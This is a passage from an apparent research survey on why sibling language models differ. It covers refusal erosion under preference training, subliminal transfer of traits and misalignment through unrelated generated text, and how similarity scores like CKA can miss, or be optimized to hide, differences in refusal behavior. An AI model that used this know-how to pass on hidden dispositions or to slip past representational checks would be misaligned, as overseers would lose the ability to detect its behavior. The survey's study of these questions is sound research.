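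The researchers then tried to predict a finished model's pattern across scenarios from related checkpoints, after accounting for how those checkpoints behaved without pressure. For Tülu 3 8B, its own preference-training checkpoint removed 85% of the remaining prediction error, while a model with the same base but different post-training removed only 19%. Hermes 3 and Meta's own assistant both started from Llama 3.1 8B, but in one scenario disagreement raised the chance of abandoning the verdict from 12% to 94% in Hermes 3 and only from 49% to 60% in Meta's assistant.

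These models are branches whose post-training differed in data and method, so the result is not evidence about the effect of seeds. It does fit Chang and colleagues' finding, from replacing the safety examples, that changing post-training can change which prompts cause failures even when the base model stays the same. The base model's pattern persisted more in some branches of OLMo 3 7B that went through reinforcement learning without supervised fine-tuning. For these, using the base model removed between 33% and 94% of the remaining error.

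Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025), in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion about cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate". They fine-tuned OLMo 7B and T5 11B on each other's instruction data, with three seeds per combination, and scored each resulting model on 32 biases. Models with the same pretrained base had more similar biases than models with the same instruction data, and the fine-tuning seed caused only small differences.

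The disagreement may come largely from what each group changed. OLMo and T5 have different architectures, sizes and pretraining data, so they differ much more than siblings do. Itzhak and colleagues also compared average scores for each bias, while Huang and Cai compared individual scenarios. Neither experiment included two pretraining runs of the same recipe. D'Amour and colleagues did test repeated pretraining runs for gender stereotypes, but they used BERT, which is not an assistant. No one appears to have measured how much a second pretraining run would change results for sycophancy, reward hacking or emergent misalignment.

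## Can siblings that behave alike respond differently to further training?

Two siblings can score the same on behavioral tests and then change by different amounts under the same further training. This matters because developers test a checkpoint before the next training stage, and users fine-tune released models.

The response to training can itself serve as a metric. A researcher applies one update, with the same data and settings, to both siblings and compares how far a chosen behavior moves in each. If *R* is the refusal rate, and *A*′ and *B*′ are the models after the update, the difference in response is

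[*R*(*A*) − *R*(*A*′)] − [*R*(*B*) − *R*(*B*′)]

For example, if A falls from 90% to 60% and B falls from 88% to 70%, the difference between their declines is 30 − 18 = 12 points. Comparing only the final rates would give 10 points, because it ignores B's lower starting point.

### Six branches and one preference update

Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) ran the most direct test of this on refusals in *Similar Models Learn Differently*. They took OLMo-2-1B, a one-billion-parameter model, after about 49 billion tokens of pretraining and trained six copies of it on 500 million more tokens each. Each copy's additional tokens came from a single source: generic web text, web text chosen by another filter, writing about norms and model behavior, safety text, mathematical web pages, or synthetic educational text. The safety text contained harmful scenarios, unsafe draft replies, and critiques or revisions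 of those drafts.

Every branch then went through the same fine-tuning on 100,000 example conversations, some of which taught it to refuse. Direct preference optimization (DPO) followed, using 60,000 pairs of responses to make the preferred response in each pair more likely relative to the other.

The group defined refusal erosion as the refusal rate after fine-tuning minus the rate after the next training stage. A branch's protection is the web branch's erosion minus its own. After fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5% of harmful requests and the safety branch 88.2%, averaged over three test sets. They also matched within about a point on capability and instruction following. DPO then removed different amounts of refusal, in percentage points:

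| Test set | Erosion, web branch | Erosion, safety branch | Protection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 | 3.3 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 | 5.2 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 | 16.2 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 | 8.2 |

The web branch ended at about 57% and the safety branch at about 64%, even though the safety branch started slightly lower. About two thirds of the average protection comes from XSTest, which is the smallest of the three sets, with 200 prompts.

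Reinforcement learning produced a similar split. The group rewarded both branches for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers, and the branches learned this about equally well, reaching 59.4% and 58.7% accuracy. During this training, the web branch's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety branch's fell by 6.1. Training on a second arithmetic task lowered the rates by 18.2 and 10.5 points. Neither DPO nor the arithmetic training targeted refusals, so these drops were side effects.

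### Order, amount and cost

The safety text preserved refusals better when it came last. Two further branches trained on both the safety text and the filtered web text, in opposite orders. Under DPO, the refusal rate averaged over the three test sets fell by about 21 points in the branch that trained on the safety text last, and by about 36 points in the branch that trained on it first.

The effect also depended on the amount of earlier pretraining. The same 500 million tokens gave 9.1 points of protection when they equaled about 1% of the earlier training, 3.0 points at about 0.1%, and 0.5 points at about 0.01%. The 3.0-point figure is very uncertain, with a standard deviation of 4.5 points between seeds. The 0.5-point figure comes from a checkpoint trained on 4 trillion tokens, which refused almost every AdvBench request even after DPO, leaving little room for a difference on that benchmark.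 If the effect depends on relative size, such a model would need about 40 billion tokens of safety text for a comparable effect.

The group repeated the comparison on Pythia-1B, a model from another family. The web branch started at 84.3% and lost 25.3 points, while the safety branch started at 79.6% and lost 10.5. The starting points were less well matched than before, but the safety branch still finished about 10 points higher.

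It is less clear which property of the text provides the protection. The writing about norms contained more explicit refusal language than the safety text but gave no consistent benefit. Synthetic educational text unrelated to safety gave clear protection on XSTest and some on BeaverTails. After DPO, the average refusal rate of the branch trained on educational text did not differ significantly from the safety branch's.

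The safety branch also kept 13.5 points more of its refusals than the web branch did on OR-Bench-Hard, a set of safe or borderline requests that models often refuse by mistake. It scored 0.9 points lower on average across four capability benchmarks, but that gap existed before DPO. The two branches' replies differed at most weakly in harmfulness, as measured by a classifier. The safety text seems to have preserved a general tendency to refuse more than an ability to pick out harmful requests. In the Pythia models, however, the two branches refused OR-Bench-Hard requests at the same rate after DPO.

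### Could other metrics have told the branches apart?

Lu and colleagues conclude that ordinary tests after fine-tuning miss a difference left by late pretraining. Their results support this for average scores, but a closer comparison before DPO might have found the difference.

The branches differed in their data as well as by chance, so the experiment does not show that a new seed alone would change refusal erosion. The three seeds covered fine-tuning, DPO and evaluation but not the 500-million-token window, so the reported spread between seeds leaves out any chance variation from that window. The repetition on Pythia makes it unlikely that such variation explains the whole result.

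The branches were also less closely matched after fine-tuning than they might seem. The difference in refusal between the web and safety branches had a *p*-value of 0.069, which is weak evidence of equality with only three seeds per branch. A joint test of all six branches gave an *F* statistic of 3.3, just above the usual 5% threshold of 3.1 for six groups of three. But the web branch started higher, so the small gap in averages cannot explain its larger loss.

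The two branches had average refusal rates of 89.5% and 88.2%, but they could still disagree on up to about 22% of requests. The group did not compare refusals prompt by prompt, although Chang and colleagues found that refusal profiles clearly separated pretraining runs.

Even a prompt-by-prompt comparison might have missed the difference, because the software always picked the most likely token and so produced only one reply per prompt. Suppose one branch refuses a request with probability 0.95 and another with probability 0.73. Both refuse every time under this setting. If DPO then divides the odds of refusing by about 7.4 in each branch, the probabilities fall to 0.72 and 0.27, and only the second branch starts to comply, because it was already closer to 0.5. Sampling 20 replies per prompt before DPO would probably have revealed such a difference, but nobody has tested whether one explains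 the result.

KL divergence might also have distinguished the branches, since they had just trained on very different text. However, Lu and colleagues report only an approximate KL between each branch before and after DPO, not between the branches themselves. Even a large KL between the branches would not have shown which one would lose more refusals.

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) give stronger evidence in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* that comparing outputs can miss a difference. They trained one 100-million-parameter model on English and Korean and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's next-token probabilities on both languages, until the KL divergence between the two models was close to zero. When they fine-tuned both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. A randomly initialized network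 that had copied the same outputs learned Korean at about the same pace as the English-only model.

These models are not siblings, because one had learned a language the other had never seen. But KL measured on the relevant text, including Korean, did not reveal a large difference in how the models would respond to training. A low KL limits how differently two models can behave now on the tested text, but not how differently they can behave after further training.

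Feng, Ghosal and colleagues found a similar hidden difference in 135-million-parameter models in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning* (2026). Some of the models had seen part of a collection of music text during pretraining. All of them were then trained on the collection until they stopped improving, and they reached almost the same loss on music. After identical fine-tuning on chemistry, the models that had seen music text in pretraining had forgotten less about music. This experiment also varied the training data, and it measured a capability through loss.

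### When only the seed differs

Evidence from siblings that differ only in seed also concerns capabilities. Yang and Park found that 278 small models varied widely in accuracy on new combinations of familiar items after identical fine-tuning. To check whether fine-tuning caused the spread, they fine-tuned seven of the pretrained models with 14 seeds each. The fine-tuning seed affected accuracy much less than the pretraining seed did, except in models near the middle of the range.

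Pretraining loss poorly predicted which models would generalize well. Only two of the 27 models with the lowest losses were among the 15 that generalized best. Training two poor models to match a good one's next-token probabilities cut the KL divergence from 0.06 to 0.03 in one case and from 0.10 to 0.02 in the other, but accuracy on new combinations stayed at about 7% after fine-tuning. Accuracy rose to 28% and 27% when the researchers instead trained the poor models to match the good one's activations at one layer and kept that objective during fine-tuning.

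They also fine-tuned publicly released Pythia siblings on facts about invented people, cities and countries. The test required combining two facts, such as the city a person lives in and the country that city belongs to. Before fine-tuning, every sibling scored zero. After the same fine-tuning, accuracy ranged from 21% to 32% across seeds at 160 million parameters and from 30% to 54% at 410 million.

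These results make it plausible that seeds also affect how well refusals persist through further training, but no published study appears to have measured refusal erosion across repeated pretraining runs. Such a study would need to repeat the further training with several seeds on copies of each run's model, to measure how much variation those seeds cause by themselves. It would also need to test more than one kind of further training, because a sibling that still refuses after DPO might stop refusing after another kind.

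### Subliminal learning

One sibling can also be trained further on another's outputs. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pick up a trait from text with no apparent connection to it, an effect they called subliminal learning. For example, they instructed a teacher model to love owls and had it continue lists of random numbers. They removed replies containing anything besides numbers, then fine-tuned a student on the rest. The student often came to prefer owls too, provided it had started from the same base model as the teacher.

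A calculation shows why a shared starting point would matter. Suppose teacher and student begin with identical weights, and the teacher takes one small gradient step *d* that strengthens the trait. On an unrelated prompt, the teacher's outputs change by about *Jd*, where *J* is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. A student trained to reproduce those outputs takes a step proportional to *J*ᵀ*Jd*. The inner product of this step with *d* is proportional to |*Jd*|², which cannot be negative, so the student's step, if small, strengthens the trait or leaves it unchanged.

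The argument works because both models have the same *J*, a point that *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) also builds on. A student with different weights has a different *J*, and its step could point in any direction relative to the teacher's. The calculation covers only one small step and does not predict how strong the transfer will be.

One possible test of whether two models are related is to give one a trait, train the other on the first model's unrelated outputs, and check whether the trait appears in the second. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model trained to count letters answered ordinary instructions, and student models were trained on those answers. A student with the same base model as the teacher gained 16.8 points in letter counting, while a student from another model family scored 9.5%, compared with 9.3% for its control.

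### Does trait transfer reveal kinship?

*Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) tested this on sibling runs. The researchers gave 160-million-parameter Pythia models a preference for an animal, had them generate numbers, and trained other Pythia models, the students, on those numbers. Control students trained on numbers from models without the preference. The table shows how often a student's preference was stronger than every control's for the same pair of models and animal, and the median increase among those students.

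| What teacher and student share | Students above every control | Median increase in the animal's probability (points) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The same pretrained model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Initialization only | 47% | 6.0 |
| Data order only | 16% | 1.9 |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 |

The rows include different mixes of animals and settings, but matched comparisons gave the same order, with transfer strongest between models from the same pretrained model and next strongest between those with a shared initialization. Sharing only the data order gave no advantage over sharing neither. In 1B models from the DataDecide suite, transfer was again strongest within one pretrained model, but shared initialization made no detectable difference. Trait transfer can therefore help show whether two models come from the same pretraining run, but it is much less useful for ranking how closely models from different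 runs are related.

The group also found that some released PolyPythia runs labeled as having different initializations shared the same one, so they had to train new runs for the comparison.

A failure to transfer is weak evidence that two models are unrelated. With early checkpoints of the Pythia runs, little transferred even when the same checkpoint was both teacher and student, and swapping teacher and student could change the strength of transfer considerably. Transfer also depends on the training method and the system prompt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found no transfer when they updated all of a model's weights, but did find it with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights. A preference for wolves appeared in 50% of replies when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13% when they left it out.

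Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) showed in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* that the method itself was not the cause. With the learning rate tuned for each setting, the smallest LoRA update made a student name cats as its favorite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% when all the weights could change. With more training data, the preference also transferred when all the weights could change. A kinship test with the wrong settings could therefore fail to detect a relationship even between two copies of one model.

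Successful transfer doesn't necessarily show that two models are related, either. When Tang and colleagues trained students on the teacher's full next-token probabilities instead of its sampled numbers, pairs from the same model had no consistent advantage. Ordinary text can also carry a trait between unrelated models. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) reports that misalignment spread most strongly through text generated by the teacher's own model family, but still spread substantially when other models wrote the text.

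Anyone who has two models' weights can test whether the models are related without training a student. *Training Leaves Traces* (Thakur and Khoury, 2026) compares patterns in the weights after removing the structure that training produces in any such network. On its GPT-2 benchmark, this perfectly separated modified descendants of a model from independently trained models and from models that had only copied its outputs. Testing for trait transfer is more useful to a developer who plans to train one sibling on another's text and needs to know whether an unwanted disposition could pass between them unnoticed.

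## What does similarity of internal representations reveal?

Two models can produce nearly the same outputs and still learn differently from further training, so researchers also compare their internal activations. They usually run both models on the same inputs and score how similarly the models arrange those inputs in activation space. The most popular score mainly reflects the few directions in which activations vary most. Siblings can match closely in those directions and still differ in a direction with less variation that controls a disposition such as refusal.

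### Computing CKA

Suppose a researcher runs two siblings on the same prompts and records one layer's activations at the last token of each prompt. This gives two tables, *X* and *Y*, with one row per prompt and one column per neuron. The columns do not correspond, because the siblings' neurons are in different orders, but the researcher can still check whether prompts that have similar activations in one model also have similar activations in the other.

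Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed centered kernel alignment (CKA) for this purpose. To compute the linear version, which most researchers use, first subtract each column's mean, so that every neuron averages zero across the prompts. Then

CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*Y*ᵀ*X*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖)

Each entry of *Y*ᵀ*X* compares one neuron from each model by multiplying their activations on every prompt and adding up the products. The bars stand for the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The numerator is large when the activations of neurons in the two models rise and fall together, and the denominator keeps the score between 0 and 1.

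CKA can also be computed by comparing prompts instead of neurons. For each model, we can tabulate the dot products between its representations of every pair of prompts. CKA is the cosine between the two tables, so it is high when prompts with similar representations in one model also have similar representations in the other.

Rotating or reflecting a model's activations leaves these dot products unchanged, and multiplying all the activations by one number scales them all equally, so neither operation affects CKA. CKA therefore suits comparisons between siblings. The differences in neuron order and rotation that make unaligned loss barriers hard to interpret don't change it, so the models don't need to be aligned first.

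CKA is sensitive to changes that stretch some directions more than others, while measures based on canonical correlation analysis (CCA), which finds the combinations of neurons that correlate best between two models, ignore them. Kornblith and colleagues argued against ignoring these changes, partly because siblings tend to share the directions along which their activations vary most, so the amount of variation is informative. They also proved that a measure that ignores such changes generally cannot tell layers apart once each layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs being compared.

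### Procrustes distance and nearest neighbors

Procrustes distance measures what remains after rotating one model's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible. If both tables are centered and scaled to a Frobenius norm of 1, it is

distance = 2 − 2‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖∗

where ‖·‖∗ is the nuclear norm, the sum of a matrix's singular values (the factors by which it stretches space in different directions). The distance runs from 0 to 2, and subtracting half of it from 1 gives a similarity score. The rotation itself is also useful for moving vectors between models.

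Nearest-neighbor overlap is a more local measure. For each prompt, the researcher lists the ten closest prompts in each model and counts how many appear on both lists. *RL's Razor* (2025) defines a hybrid called CKNNA, which computes CKA using only pairs of inputs that are near neighbors in both models. CKNNA is a poor choice for finding differences between siblings because it drops every pair that is close in one model and far apart in the other.

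### A direction with 1% of the variance

Suppose two siblings' activations vary along just two components. The large component holds 99% of the variance and is identical in both models. The small one holds the other 1% and is completely unrelated between them. CKA weights each component by the square of its share of the variance, so the score is

0.99² / (0.99² + 0.01²) = 0.9801 / 0.9802 ≈ 0.9999

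Other measures give the same pair very different scores:

| Measure | Similarity |
| --- | --- |
| Linear CKA | 0.9999 |
| Procrustes similarity | 0.99 |
| Mean squared CCA correlation | 0.5 |

If the large component reflects a prompt's topic and the small one determines whether the model refuses, the siblings could refuse unrelated sets of prompts and still have a CKA of 0.9999. A component's variance does not determine its effect on the model's behavior, since later layers can amplify a small signal or discard a large one.

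Nearest-neighbor overlap might reveal the difference. If the large component takes only two values and splits 1,000 prompts into two groups of 500, the small component alone determines which prompts within each group are closest. The siblings' lists of ten nearest neighbors would then overlap by only about 2%, the amount expected by chance.

CKA is most likely to miss differences in low-variance directions when a few other directions hold most of the variance. If 100 components instead held 1% each and one of them was unrelated between the two models, CKA would fall to 0.99. *Logic Before Language* (Cheng, Aletras and Valentino, 2026) found that variance in its language models first spread across more directions during training and later became concentrated in fewer. Fully trained siblings may therefore be harder to tell apart by CKA than siblings partway through training.

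CKA is even less sensitive to differences in rare behavior. Suppose refusing adds a vector about as long as a typical activation, but only on one prompt in 1,000. That vector accounts for about 0.1% of the variance. Even if two siblings refused entirely different prompts, CKA would fall by only about one part in a million. As a difference becomes rarer, average KL shrinks in proportion to its frequency, while this drop in CKA shrinks with the square of its frequency.

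### Do the scores track behavior?

Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image classifiers with ten layers each, trained from different initial weights. For each layer in one network, they looked for the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was the corresponding one. It was 99.3% of the time with CKA, compared with 45.4% with linear regression and 1.4% to 15.1% with CCA-based measures. In transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

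A measure does well on this test by finding siblings alike, but someone looking for differences needs nearly the opposite. When the group looked more closely, they found that two siblings' representations matched mainly along their largest directions. In the final hidden layer, which has 64 units, the siblings shared only about ten dimensions, the same as the number of image classes. Real siblings can therefore resemble the 99% example, with shared large components and mostly unshared small ones. CKA between siblings also rose toward 1 as networks became wider, so a high score between large models may be little evidence that they behave alike.

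Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, asked whether measures of representation similarity respond to changes that matter. They deleted components from the last layer of BERT, starting with the smallest, and measured how well a probe could still tell positive from negative film reviews. They called a change detectable once the measured distance between the original and altered representations exceeded the distance between two models pretrained from different seeds.

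| Measure | Share of components deleted before detection | Probe accuracy at that point (80% at the start) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Procrustes distance | About 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | About 55% | 75% |

Guessing would give 50%, so CKA missed the loss of more than half of the probe's accuracy above chance. Projection-weighted CCA, which gives more weight to directions that contribute more to a layer's activations, did best here, but it gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two siblings than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same network.

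The group also used models that differ in seed. In each set, they took the model with the highest accuracy on an unusual test and checked whether models with representations further from that model's also differed more from it in accuracy. The table gives the rank correlations, averaged over layers.

| Models and test | Procrustes | CKA | Projection-weighted CCA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 fine-tuning seeds of one BERT, on part of HANS | 0.55 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
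| 10 pretraining seeds × 10 fine-tuning seeds, on antonyms | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| The same 100 models, on numerical reasoning | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.03 |
| 100 seeds of an image classifier, on corrupted images | 0.06 | 0.04 | Not computed |

The HANS result is encouraging because the activations came from ordinary MNLI sentences, so a measurement on familiar text was informative about behavior on unfamiliar text, as with the loss barriers between fine-tuned BERT classifiers. But the correlations were much weaker when pretraining seeds also varied, the case more relevant to sibling pretraining runs. Ding and colleagues suggest that accuracy may have varied less on those tests, or that variation from pretraining and fine-tuning is harder to account for together.

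Their benchmark may also underrate the measures. It compares models only by accuracy, so it gives a lower score to a measure that separates two siblings with equal accuracy but different mistakes. Refusal profiles would be a fairer standard.

*ReSi* (2024) extended this kind of testing to 24 similarity measures, with six tests on language, vision and graph networks. The benchmark is meant to help researchers choose a measure for a particular domain or architecture. It does not cover preprocessing of the activations, which can greatly affect the scores.

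### Changing the score without changing the behavior

One unusual prompt can almost eliminate CKA between two otherwise identical sets of activations. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, proved this by copying a set of activations and moving some of the points in the copy. If a single point moves very far away, CKA between the original and the copy approaches

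(*s* / (*n* − 1)) × √*D*

Here *n* is the number of prompts, *s* is the moved activation's squared length before the move divided by the average squared length, and *D* is roughly the number of directions with substantial variance. With 10,000 prompts, a moved activation of typical length (*s* ≈ 1) and *D* = 100, CKA falls from 1 to about 0.001, even though the other 9,999 activations are unchanged.

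Moving the point does not change the network's output if the next layer's weights map the direction of the move to zero. Davari and colleagues also showed that moving a whole group of points can sharply lower CKA even though the same linear classifier still separates the groups equally well. They used optimization to raise or lower CKA between networks without substantially changing the networks' behavior.

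An extreme prompt can also hide differences between siblings. If it produces a very large activation in both, it dominates both tables of dot products and pushes CKA toward 1, however differently the siblings represent the other prompts. Davari and colleagues cite earlier work that traced high CKA between the later layers of large networks to a few dominant inputs. Researchers should therefore recompute the score without the most extreme prompts. If it changes a lot, the original score depended more on those prompts than on how similarly the siblings represent the rest.

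### What recent language models show

Cheng and colleagues recently trained language models with 254 million parameters on 10 billion tokens, using three seeds for each of four training methods. They computed CKA between every pair of layers within each model, then correlated the resulting patterns across seeds. The mean correlations were between 0.993 and 0.996.

These correlations show that siblings change their representations from layer to layer in similar ways, but the siblings could still represent any particular request very differently. Suppose one model's prompt labels were shuffled in the same way at every layer, so that the activations for prompt 1 were labeled as prompt 47, and so on. CKA between that model's own layers would not change, because the labels would still match across layers, but CKA between the model and its sibling would drop sharply.

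The same experiments also compared different models' activations directly. Before ordinary pretraining on about 100 billion tokens, one model had trained on formal logic and another on formal languages made of nested brackets. Both ended with a perplexity of 11.074, but the logic model averaged 87.4% accuracy on 17 simple tasks and the bracket model averaged 80.3%. The logic model also had lower CKA similarity than the bracket model to a model that had skipped this preliminary stage, particularly in the middle layers.

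CKA detected a difference between models with equal loss but unequal abilities. However, the longer runs used only one seed each, and the group did not report direct CKA between siblings. Without that noise floor, it is hard to tell how much of the lower CKA came from the logic training rather than chance.

### Similar predictions, different representations

Representations can also differ between models whose predictions are almost identical. Nielsen and colleagues prove a theorem about this that concerns the last step of a language model, where the network has turned the preceding text into one vector and has another vector for each possible next token. The dot product of the text's vector with a token's vector is that token's raw score, or logit.

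If two such models give exactly the same probabilities on every text, their vectors must be related by an invertible linear transformation. This requires both the text vectors and the token vectors to span the whole space, which is realistic for language models because they have many more tokens than dimensions. Even then, CKA can be below 1, since the transformation may stretch some directions more than others.

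The guarantee doesn't hold when the probabilities are close but not equal. For example, one model's token vectors could lie around a circle, with each text near the vector of its most likely next token. A second model could have the tokens in a different order around the circle, with the texts moved along with them. Both models would choose the same token for every text, but the tokens would have different neighbors. The vector for "cat" might be next to "dog" in one model and "chair" in the other.

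Lengthening every token vector makes both models more certain of their shared choice, so their disagreement about the unlikely tokens contributes less to KL, but the text vectors do not change. In a simulation, increasing the length from 3 to 18 reduced KL from 0.89 to 0.0001, while the mean canonical correlation between the models' text vectors, which is 1 for a perfect linear match, stayed at or below 0.001.

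This proves that such pairs exist, but not that training commonly produces them. The group did find a similar rearrangement in two image classifiers trained on the same data. One placed trucks between cars and ships, while the other placed them between cars and horses. Their test losses were nearly equal, at 1.19 and 1.18, but the KL divergence between their predictions was about 1.1. The example therefore shows that models with similar losses can have different representations, but not that models with nearly equal predictions can. The theorem also covers only the final layer.

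### A distance that does carry over

Closeness does guarantee similar representations if the researcher measures it in logits. In a follow-up, Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2026), in *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, define the logit distance *d* as the root mean squared difference between two models' logits, after shifting them to average zero for each text and summing the squared differences over all tokens. They prove that

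mean canonical correlation ≥ 1 − *d*² / (*m* × *μ*)

where *m* is the number of dimensions in the final layer and *μ* is the variance of one model's logits along the weakest of its *m* main directions. If that direction varies very little, the logits have to match very closely before the guarantee is useful.

A small KL also limits the logit distance *d*, but only if both models give every token at least some minimum probability *τ*, and the limit is too loose to be useful in practice. Under that condition, *d*² is at most 4(ln *τ*)²/*τ* times KL. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, *τ* cannot exceed 1/50,000, so the multiplier is at least 23 million. A KL of 0.001 would then guarantee, at best, that *d*² is below about 23,000.

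The same paper tested what this means for trained networks. A teacher network learned to recognize both the class of a bird in an image and an attribute such as its crest color. Student networks then learned to match either the teacher's probabilities, by minimizing KL, or its logits.

| Network | Class accuracy | Attribute accuracy from a linear probe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teacher | 91% | 92% |
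| Student trained on KL | 93% | 6% |
| Students trained on logits (two methods) | 92% | 72% and 75% |

The student trained on KL classified birds as well as its teacher but had lost nearly all the attribute information that a linear probe could read (guessing would give 3%). The students trained on logits also ended up closer to the teacher in KL, so the two kinds of student were not equally close to it. These were image networks with only ten dimensions in the final layer, and Nielsen and colleagues have yet to repeat the experiment on language models. Still, the result fits Yang and Park's finding that matching a better sibling's activations improved later learning while matching its probabilities did not.

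A difference in rare misbehavior affects squared logit distance more than KL, but harmless differences can outweigh it. In the amplification example, the two models begin a harmful reply with probabilities of 1 in 1,000,000 and 1 in 10,000. The KL between them is below 0.0004 nats in either direction, but the logarithms of the two probabilities differ by 4.6, which adds about 21 to the squared logit distance. Harmless differences of 0.5 on each of 50,000 tokens would add 12,500, so here too a researcher would have to look at particular tokens instead of the total.

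### Restricting CKA to chosen prompts or directions

In the 1% example, researchers could compute CKA on a set of harmful requests, some refused and some not, instead of on ordinary text. The component that controls refusal should account for more of the variance on these requests. If its share rose from 1% to 30% and it remained unrelated between siblings, CKA would fall from 0.9999 to about 0.84, a difference a researcher could notice.

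But CKA is biased upward when there are few prompts. For two unrelated sets of activations with *p* neurons and *n* prompts, the ordinary formula gives a CKA of about *p*/(*n* + *p*) if the variance is spread evenly. With 2,048 neurons and 500 prompts, that is 0.80. Even the 3,212 jailbreak prompts that Chang and colleagues used would give about 0.39. The bias is smaller when the variance is concentrated, and researchers can also use an unbiased version of CKA, which *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) lists among the standard variants.

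Versions of CKA that emphasize nearby inputs may be better at detecting fine distinctions, but they need more data. *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets* (2024) reports that, in image models, the most local version needed 30,000 images for stable results, compared with 10,000 for linear CKA. The most local version was also more sensitive to the choice of images. Some of that sensitivity could reflect real differences between sibling runs, and some would be noise.

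The prompts can also make models look alike. If many jailbreak prompts share the same wrapper, almost any network will represent them similarly because they contain mostly the same words. Chang and colleagues had a similar problem with refusal rates and subtracted the average effects of wrappers and requests. A researcher could do the same with activations before computing CKA.

Comparing the models along a chosen direction keeps larger components from affecting the score. If each model is represented by one number per prompt, such as its activation along its refusal direction, linear CKA becomes the squared correlation between the two lists of numbers. This is easy to interpret, but it depends on having found the right direction in both models. It also loses the main advantage of a general measure, which is that it might reveal a difference nobody thought to look for. Ding and colleagues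 make a similar point about comparing models only through a few chosen probes.

Even a perfect match at one layer would not guarantee the same behavior, because the siblings' later layers could use the same activations differently. For example, one model might refuse requests at a weaker signal of harm than the other does.

Comparing replies is simpler and more direct when the models already produce refusals, so restricted CKA would be most useful for base models. A researcher could compute it on harmful requests for the 75 base models that Chang and colleagues studied, then check whether the pairs with the most similar activations also had the most similar refusal profiles after safety training. If they did, developers could use CKA to predict, before safety training, whether two pretraining runs will produce assistants that refuse different requests.

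## Do probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries carry over between siblings?

Researchers build probes, steering vectors and feature dictionaries from a single model's activations. These tools generally fail when applied unchanged to a sibling from another pretraining run, but some work well after a rotation aligns the two models' activations. Whether a tool carries over is a weak measure of how far siblings' dispositions have diverged, because the same steering vector can work in two siblings that refuse different requests.

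### Moving a tool from one model to another

A probe consists of a list of weights *w* and a number *b*. It computes the score *w* · *h* + *b* from an activation *h*, and a positive score means that the property it was trained to detect is present. A researcher who has trained a probe on model A can compute the same score from sibling B's activations at the same layer, because the siblings have the same number of neurons. However, the neurons in A do not correspond to the neurons in the same positions in B.

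A steering vector is a model's average activation on examples that show a behavior minus its average activation on examples that do not. Adding a multiple of this vector to the activations while the model writes should make the behavior more common. The refusal direction is the same difference, computed on harmful and harmless instructions. Chang and colleagues take this definition from Arditi and colleagues (2024), who proposed that a single direction controls whether a model refuses.

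A sparse autoencoder has two parts. The encoder turns an activation into a long list of feature strengths, most of them zero. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's own direction and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. The usual score is

explained variance = 1 − (squared error of the reconstruction) / (squared error of always guessing the mean activation)

A perfect reconstruction scores 1, guessing the mean scores 0, and anything worse than the mean is negative.

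To align siblings A and B, a researcher runs both on the same text, subtracts each model's mean activation, and fits the Procrustes rotation *R* from A's activations to B's. This requires equal widths, paired inputs and a linear relationship between the two spaces (*The Geometry of Meaning in Neural Manifolds*, 2026). Siblings have equal widths, and running both on any text produces the pairs, so only the linear relationship is in doubt.

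A steering vector needs only the rotation. A probe also needs a correction for the two models' different means, which *Beyond Coordinate Gauge* (2026) works out for the final layer of a classifier. If *μ*ₐ and *μ*ᵦ are the mean activations of A and B, the transferred probe computes

score in B = (*Rw*) · (*h* − *μ*ᵦ) + *w* · *μ*ₐ + *b*

Suppose that A's activation along some direction is 3 on harmful prompts and 1 on harmless ones, so the probe subtracts 2 and flags whatever is positive. B makes the same distinction along another direction, with values of 5 and 3. The rotation maps A's direction to B's, but a probe that still subtracts 2 will flag every prompt, so the correction makes it subtract 4 instead.

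Like CKA, the fit mostly follows the directions in which activations vary most, so it may line up a direction with little variance badly.

### Training the map instead

In model stitching, researchers train the map on a task. They run an input through the early layers of one model (the source), apply the map as a new layer, and feed the result to the later layers of another model (the receiver). For transformers, *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations* (2021) uses a linear function applied to each token separately. Researchers keep both models frozen and train only the new layer, to match either the correct answers or the receiver's own outputs (*Similarity of Neural Network Models*, 2023). If the combined model performs almost as well as the original receiver, they consider the two models functionally similar at the layers where they were joined.

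*Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) stitched together image networks that differed only in their initial weights or data order. A single trained layer matched networks with different initial weights surprisingly well, according to *Latent Communication in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024).

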